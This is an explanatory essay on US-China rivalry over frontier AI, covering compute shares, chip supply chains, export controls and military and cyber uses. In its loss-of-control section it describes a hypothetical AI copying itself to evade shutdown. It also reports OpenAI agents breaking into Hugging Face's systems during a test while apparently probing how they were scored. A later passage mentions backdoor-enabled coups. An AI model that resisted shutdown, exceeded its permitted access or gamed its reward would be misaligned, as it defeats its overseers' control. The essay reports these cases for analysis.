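# Great-power competition over advanced AI: which states could control it, and why they find it hard to cooperate

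## The contest and its main parties

The United States and China are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence, which both governments treat as a matter of national security as well as commerce. American and Chinese companies build the technology, while their governments fund them, regulate them and try to keep the most useful parts of it from each other. Other states matter mostly because they have something the two rivals need. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. The Gulf monarchies have spare capital and energy, and the European Union has a market large enough that foreign companies accept its rules. The rivalry between the United States and China now also includes biotechnology.

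### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single system can write software, summarise a contract and work through a physics problem, whereas older AI programs did a single task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but would not count as one today.

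Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are random at the start of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model can write grammatically, recall many facts and do a fair amount of reasoning. Developers then train it further on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Researchers call the general method deep learning. It has dominated the field for at least a decade because its performance improves steadily with more data and computing power (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

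That computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, which developers need in large numbers. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each word fragment of training text. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion word fragments, would therefore take roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. One Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, so training would take more than 9,000 years on a single chip and about five weeks on a hundred thousand. Running the finished model also takes chips every time somebody uses it.

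Chips need electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that in January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined performance of more than 15 million H100s. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, that hardware draws over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. That averages about two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the five-week run above would need about 70 megawatts throughout.

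Data is the ingredient least tied to any one country, because much of it comes from the public internet, though developers also pay for expert-written material and private archives. Few researchers have run training at this scale, and companies compete fiercely to hire them. All of these ingredients cost money, and the gap between the United States and China is wide. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

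Even so, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. The database includes only selected models, so Poleg's chart covers the largest known ones and not everything a country does with AI. He also has to divide multinational models among countries.

Hardware explains much of this pattern but not all of it. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries, which together have more than China. They still train few large models, probably because their share is scattered over dozens of countries and American companies own a good part of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft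 and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they run data centres on several continents. China's smaller stock serves a handful of large companies, which have experienced engineers, a huge home market and a government that has wanted this industry for years.

Latecomers also have to keep up with rapid growth in computing power. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that buys the same amount of computing power this year as last year has its share of new capacity fall by about 60%.

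### Three senses of control

Controlling AI can mean being able to build it. In 2026, an American company such as OpenAI can train a frontier model, but no company in Brazil can.

Control can also mean being able to deny advanced AI to others. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect in November 2026, on the day the American and Chinese presidents met, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China has restricted exports too. In 2025 it put export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries depend on, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

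Finally, control can mean setting the rules for how people use the technology. The European Union's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they trained them.

Who controls advanced AI can depend on which sense of control is meant. The Netherlands has no frontier model, but its government can decide who buys the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. The European Union writes rules for systems that its own companies mostly do not build. A company can also choose to give up one kind of control. The developer of an open-weight model is able to build advanced AI, but it gives up the power to deny others access when it publishes the trained parameters, because anyone with enough compute can then run and modify the model.

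### The contest since 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued the first broad export controls on AI chips, which required companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced chips or the equipment to make them. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company little known abroad, published R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well in DeepSeek's own tests as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models on sale. The Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government presented a plan for the global governance of AI.

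Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met three times in 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that after their Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. In Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

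The 2017 and 2025 plans set out what each government wants. In the translation published as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), the State Council wrote that AI had become "a new focus of international competition". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and lead in theory, technology and applications by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The State Council gave companies the main role in choosing technologies and government the role of planning and support. It also called for military and civilian researchers to share results, and for China to have AI laws and ethical norms in place by 2025.

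In the plan, the State Council conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had nowhere near enough top researchers. Beijing therefore knew about these weaknesses five years before Washington imposed its chip controls. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by the plan's translators, warned that the document was full of vague and grandiose ambitions, as such central documents usually are, but still found real signals in it.

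The American plan is blunter. It begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" (reprinted in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, 2025). The administration reasons that the country with the biggest AI "ecosystem" will set the standards everyone else follows and gain economic and military benefits ("economic and security" benefits, on its web page *AI Action Plan*). *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarises the policy as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad.

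The administration assumes that control in the first sense brings control in the third, so that whoever builds the most will also set the rules. This may be right, but the plan's opening gives no argument for it, and the European Union does not fit it easily. The comparison with the space race in the same passage is also imperfect, because the two sides have no agreed finishing line like the Moon landing, except perhaps superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

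At the September summit, the White House announced that the two leaders would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Trump dislikes because "artificial" sounds fake to him, CBS News reported. In official American usage, "super intelligence" can now mean any AI, including the kind in a customer-service chatbot.

### Why biotechnology belongs to the same contest

Biotechnology uses living cells and their molecules to make things. Like AI, it has both civilian and military uses, and this is the similarity that most worries governments. The same techniques for reading, editing and synthesising DNA can help make a vaccine, a hardier strain of wheat or a more dangerous virus. An inspector who saw only the equipment would have trouble telling which of these its users intended to make.

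AI also speeds up the research. A protein's three-dimensional shape largely determines what it does, and biologists used to spend months or years working out a single one. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, often within minutes, and in 2022 the company published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Predictions still have to be tested in the laboratory, and drugs in clinical trials, so better AI doesn't immediately produce better medicine. But a country with stronger AI can search more candidates and discard the bad ones sooner, whether it is looking for medicines or harmful agents. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI could favour attackers over defenders in this field by helping states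 or smaller groups invent new biological weapons.

### The security dilemma and loss of control

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose American engineers train a model to find flaws in the software that runs the US power grid so they can fix them. The same model could find flaws in China's grid. Officials in Beijing can't see how Washington plans to use it, so they order an equivalent, which gives Washington a reason to want a better one. This can continue even if neither government wishes the other harm.

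AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what a system can do are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. The official plans show traces of the dilemma. In 2017 China's State Council justified its programme by what "the world's major developed countries" were already doing. In 2025 Trump justified his by saying that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*. Either fear of a rival or plain ambition could explain these statements, and we can't tell which from the documents alone.

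Loss of control is an outcome in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. For example, a system might spread copies of itself across the internet because a shutdown would keep it from reaching the goal it had in training. It would not need malice or consciousness to do this.

Milder failures have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI contained them, so this was not a full loss of control. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Researchers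 disagree about how far such behaviour could go. In a 2023 survey of AI specialists that the same paper discusses, 40% saw at least an even chance that AI would emerge by 2043 that seeks power for itself.

Each of the two dangers makes the other worse. A government that fears its rival is close behind has a reason to shorten its companies' safety testing, because months of testing may let the rival take the lead. Yet if a system does escape its developers' control, it will matter little which country they worked in. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected.

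## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

Governments have reason to race only if they think a lead in AI is worth having. A state can gain power from a better model only through the soldiers, hackers, companies or researchers who use it, and each group would add to that power in a different way.

### Military power

Armies spend much of their effort finding targets and deciding which to attack. Satellites and drones take far more pictures than analysts can look at, so software that picks out missile launchers saves hours. Other software can suggest which unit should fire and which weapon it should use. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one, saves the minutes that approval would take and keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. The side with better AI would strike launchers before they moved, while its opponent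 would fire at places they had already left.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to speed up this kind of analysis. The resulting Maven Smart System combines sensor and intelligence feeds on one screen, where users identify targets, weigh responses and follow the results (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). More than 100,000 people now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but that figure doesn't show whether units with Maven fight better than units without it.

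The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has described ten further military and intelligence projects. The main priority is automatic target recognition, according to Report's Russian-language summary, *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). The Army plans to fit its future XM30 fighting vehicle with sensors that find and track enemy drones. Special Operations Command is building a system to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together. The Marine Corps is testing AI agents that help small units decide what to do when they lose contact with their commanders. Intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite images for military sites, but many of the other projects are still plans or trials.

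Strategists in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) divide military modernisation into three stages. These are mechanisation, which brought tanks and aircraft, informatisation, which linked them through sensors and networks, and "intelligentisation", in which AI helps to run the whole force. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was approaching. PLA theorists expect that the side that understands the situation and decides faster will win, because it can paralyse the enemy's command system without destroying every unit.

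AI advice on command decisions has an obvious appeal for China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. PLA newspapers have complained for years that some officers can't judge a battlefield situation or make operational decisions. An AI adviser might make up for their inexperience, or it might give them bad advice that they don't know enough to question. The PLA publishes little about which systems its units use, so outsiders can compare its doctrine with American programmes much more easily than they can compare results.

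The main constraint on both armies is probably their supply of weapons. Faster targeting uses up missiles faster, and Stanley said that the recent war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon needs a better view of its own munitions stocks. Drone supply depends on manufacturing, and China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. The United States could therefore have better targeting software and still run out of missiles and drones before China does.

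### Cyber operations

A government with better hacking AI could break into more foreign networks and stay in them longer. It could steal weapons designs or prepare to shut down a port or power grid in a crisis.

The best public measurements of this ability come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In May 2026, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February the institute had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every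 attempt, so these tasks can no longer measure its limits.

The institute also tests models on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview got through one of them, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results from a harder one. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

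No human defenders were watching that network, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the researchers intended, as Mathur notes. The institute still thinks the models can probably do more than they showed. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

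Breaking into a ministry's network also doesn't, by itself, make the ministry do what you want. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that few cyberattacks have had a very large impact, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. A defender with a similar model can look for the same flaws and fix them. And a government that threatens to use its hidden access gives the target a reason to look for it. A lead in hacking is therefore probably more useful for spying, or for the opening hours of a war, than for extracting concessions in peacetime.

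### Economic growth

The economic route is slower. Companies use AI to produce more with the same staff, the economy grows, and the government can spend more on research, weapons and foreign aid without raising tax rates. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 4% a year and the other by 2%. After twenty years the first economy will be nearly 50% larger than the second. If both countries spend the same share of their economies on defence, the first country's military budget will also be nearly 50% larger.

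Some researchers expect much more than two extra percentage points of growth. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. People still have to decide what is worth building, test it and find users for it.

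For this route to give one state power over another, the gains also have to be unequal. If an American company rents its model to factories in Vietnam, Vietnamese output rises too. The United States gains an advantage only if American firms use AI better than foreign customers do, or if those customers come to depend on a service that the US government could cut off.

### AI that speeds up AI research

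AI could also design and train better AI. Each improved system would do this faster than the last, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Some experts believe that beyond a certain point even a small lead would keep growing until nobody could catch up, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The same lead in months gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another, and we can measure how capable their systems are. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable.

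The laboratories' own figures show AI taking over much of this work in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Those last two figures come from ratings by the company's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

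None of this shows that AI can keep improving itself without people. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, as Help Net Security reported. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of frontier capabilities has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If AI were already multiplying the speed of its own development, I would expect that rise to accelerate.

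Rendall and colleagues think we are arguably already seeing the early stages, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Even if they are right, an explosion may not follow. Research also takes experiments, which need chips. A laboratory with a thousand times as many automated researchers but the same number of chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run. New ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether better AI can overcome these two limits is the least certain part of this route, and nobody has yet measured it well.

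### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage". This is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, or in Bostrom's words to achieve "complete world domination".

His argument depends on how fast AI improves. If it goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish that transition before the next one starts it, even with a lead of only a few months. Its owner could then invent weapons, break into networks and plan campaigns faster than anyone else could respond. If the transition takes decades, several projects will go through it together, and no single one is likely to get far enough ahead to do this. Amadori and colleagues report that people who expect a fast transition talk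 of missile defences that could stop a nuclear counterattack, coordinated swarms of drones, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to turning a lead in AI into power over other states. A country has a second-strike force if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to hit back, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. Suppose a rival has ten of these submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only about 60% of the time. Its leaders would be accepting a 40% risk of losing several cities while relying on a system that nobody had tried in a real war.

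Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the strike would have failed. But nuclear weapons deter only some actions, and no government would launch them because a rival's companies had taken over its export markets.

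The leader would also have to stay ahead, which is hard because other developers copy quickly. The AI Security Institute finds that open-weight models now match closed ones on cyber tasks four to seven months after the closed models are released, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models may gain abilities like those of the Astra models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems once fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

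Stealing a model would be even quicker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level would keep out a well-resourced state that made the theft a priority. The state would still need chips to run the stolen model. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it could run about a fifth as many copies, which matters a great deal if the copies are doing research or directing drones.

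Putting new technology to use also takes time. Approval to run new software at the Pentagon can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov, though officials are reviewing the process. Over 18 months, the cyber tasks AI can complete would become about fourteen times as long, at the doubling rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February. Maven has taken nine years to reach its present number of users. A superintelligent system might design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but factories would still have to build thousands of them, at first with the machines they already had.

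Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any level of AI beats every level below it. They imagine capability as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. An intelligence explosion could create the larger gap, but it would also make a country more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage over anyone. They also expect rivals to consider sabotage before the gap gets that wide.

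They admit that none of these objections is conclusive. For example, AI might improve the defence of data centres as much as it improves attacks on them, and then theft would no longer help rivals catch up.

Even if a country won, it isn't clear who within it would hold power. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system overturns the government that paid for it. An engineer might do this with a hidden backdoor.

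I think a decisive advantage is possible but unlikely to follow from a lead of a few months. The leader would need an unusually fast jump in capability, and would have to keep it secure and under control and turn it into working weapons before its rivals reacted. Winning a regional war or driving a hard bargain over trade would take much less. In formal models of racing, each side has more reason to take risks when coming first is worth more.

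### Ding's rival theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy such as electricity or computing, gives the most power to the state that spreads it most widely. Spreading it takes decades, because firms have to reorganise their work around it. A country mainly needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, and it needs few star scientists.

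One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States pulled ahead of Germany economically. If power came from dominating the newest industries, Germany should have taken the lead, because it led the world in chemistry and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that one part could replace another. American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and common standards for things like screw threads helped methods spread between industries.

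The case is a good one, but the United States also had a huge home market, plenty of coal and iron, and millions of immigrants, so it is hard to say how much of its rise came from spreading machine tools. Ding is mainly explaining long-run economic power, and a narrow lead is sometimes enough when war comes soon. Germany's lead in chemistry mattered a great deal in the First World War, because a new process for making ammonia let it keep producing explosives after the British blockade cut off its nitrates from Chile.

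Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ding and Allan Dafoe, in a separate study of earlier general-purpose technologies, thought it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will spread as slowly as those technologies did. A factory owner in 1900 needed engineers to install electric motors, but an AI system that can do the engineer's job might install itself, which would make a shortage of engineers matter much less. The software study above suggests that AI can't do this yet. For now, Ding's theory gives Washington and Beijing a reason to worry less about who has the best model this month and more about how many hospitals, factories and army units can use a good one.

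### Three doctrines and the policies they lead to

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about AI into three doctrines. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to control it and gain a decisive advantage. Those who hold the extinction doctrine agree that superintelligence would be that powerful, but expect humans to lose control of it, and probably to die out or permanently lose their say over the future. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work people do now, while separate states and something like today's economy survive. Many experts don't fit neatly into one group. Two of the four writers work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and the paper ends with a call for international coordination.

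Suppose an American laboratory tells the White House that its new model can do most AI research by itself, and that its engineers aren't sure it will always obey them. An adviser who believes the leader in AI could dominate other states would want to keep going, guard the model closely and deny China the chips to build its own. The government might offer Beijing a deal once it had clearly won. An adviser who fears that AI could cause human extinction would want to stop the project and call Beijing that day, because a Chinese laboratory with the same model would be just as dangerous to Americans. A third adviser would see a promising product with a reliability problem and want it tested and sold. This adviser would spend more time on unemployment, fraud and who pays when the system makes a mistake, and would see no need for a crash programme or a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

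These advisers can also misread their counterparts abroad. If Beijing subsidises data centres to make its factories more productive, an American official who believes in dominance may mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and respond accordingly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the bombs were.

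## Who makes and who holds the computing power

Whichever doctrine a government believes, its plans depend on how many AI chips it can get. No country makes them alone. Even a single step in making them can be hard to assign to one country, because a company may have its headquarters in one country and its factories in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, split the AI supply chain into 14 layers and count where companies are based separately from where production takes place. By their count, companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts production for only one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They add that neither headquarters nor production is enough to give a government control.

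### From the design to the data centre

American companies dominate chip design. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes most of the world's AI compute to chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, all American except Huawei. Nvidia alone accounts for more than half. American buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips can rent Google's, while Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei's, which are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

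Factories print chip designs onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it, and they took roughly two decades to develop. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. Engineers can still print small features with them by exposing the same layer several times, but each exposure takes time and adds errors. China can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines, though it has bought many of the older ones. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese substitutes for the extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

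TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It began building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, with a process at least a generation older than its best in Taiwan. Even TSMC, which already knew how to make such chips, took nearly four years to create a partial substitute for its Taiwanese factories. The densest process in mass production at SMIC, China's best chipmaker, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

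A processor is only useful if data reaches it quickly enough, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make about four-fifths of it, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

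Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a piece of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, also in Taiwan. The American company Amkor broke ground on a packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. China is stronger in packaging than at any earlier step, because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades.

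The finished chips go into servers. Taiwanese companies assemble most of these servers, many of them in Mexico. According to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, Mexico supplies roughly a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods, a category that also includes cooling and electrical equipment. Assembly is the easiest step to move, and a new line might take a year to set up.

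Some of the cheaper parts would be harder to replace. China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, which hold nearly all electronic components. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warns in *Chained to China* (2025) that losing these boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers use. Even a small share can matter, because a chip factory can stop if it lacks a single chemical.

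### How much each country has

Epoch AI has published three sets of national shares, which seem to disagree:

| What the figures measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10% |
| Who owned AI compute at the end of 2025 | over 70%, for five companies alone | just over 5% |
| Where known clusters of AI chips stood in May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

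The customs figures in the first row count chips by destination country. The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts them by owner, wherever the chips are located. Chips in a Microsoft data centre in Europe therefore count as American in the second row but not in the first.

Smuggling probably explains most of the gap between the 10% and 5% figures for China's share of computing power, because the 5% figure, which is based on ownership, leaves out smuggled chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, so the total was about 20 million and China's share was a little over 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise China's share to more than 8%.

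The 15% figure is the least reliable of the three. It comes from Epoch AI's list of clusters (groups of chips wired together to work as one machine), and many owners don't disclose theirs. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese totals in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds, but China's share could be higher or lower than 15%, because the list misses American clusters too.

China's share has also been falling. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's customs data, reports that the United States received 60 to 63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number over the whole period, but its chips were weaker. American companies are still spending far more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest five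 would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major technology companies.

None of the three rows includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese laboratory can, for example, train a model on rented chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. According to a Russian-language report by ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use 4.6 million H100-equivalents in total, including rented and smuggled chips.

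ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates that the United States has more than 30 million, and that China has around 1 million from chips of Chinese design. The American lead is about thirty to one if you count only the chips China designs itself, and between six and seven to one if you count all the chips it can access. The smaller ratio is a better guide to what Chinese companies can train this year, and the larger one to what they could do if foreign supply stopped.

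### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

How much compute China can make for itself depends mainly on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026.

To compare these with Nvidia's chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. It takes the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do each second at its peak and divides by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Huawei's new Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with different memory (the 950PR and 950DT), does about 1,000 trillion, so each one counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C can't do 8-bit calculations, so Epoch uses 16-bit ones for it. The 910C's value below is Epoch's total minus the values for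 the other chips.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

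Huawei's older 910C chip has more computing power than its newer 950. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres, many of which TSMC made. Huawei now has to rely on SMIC, whose process leaves more defects than TSMC's, and a larger piece is more likely to contain one. Huawei probably reduced the pieces in the 950 to about 400 square millimetres so that more of them would work.

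Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. Huawei's chips will have the power of 880,000 H100s, which is 3.8% of Nvidia's total. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each will be between six and seven times as powerful on average. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, Huawei's total would reach 6% of Nvidia's.

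Neither company accounts for all of its country's AI chips. Cambricon and others also design them in China, but the comparison leaves out much more on the American side. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

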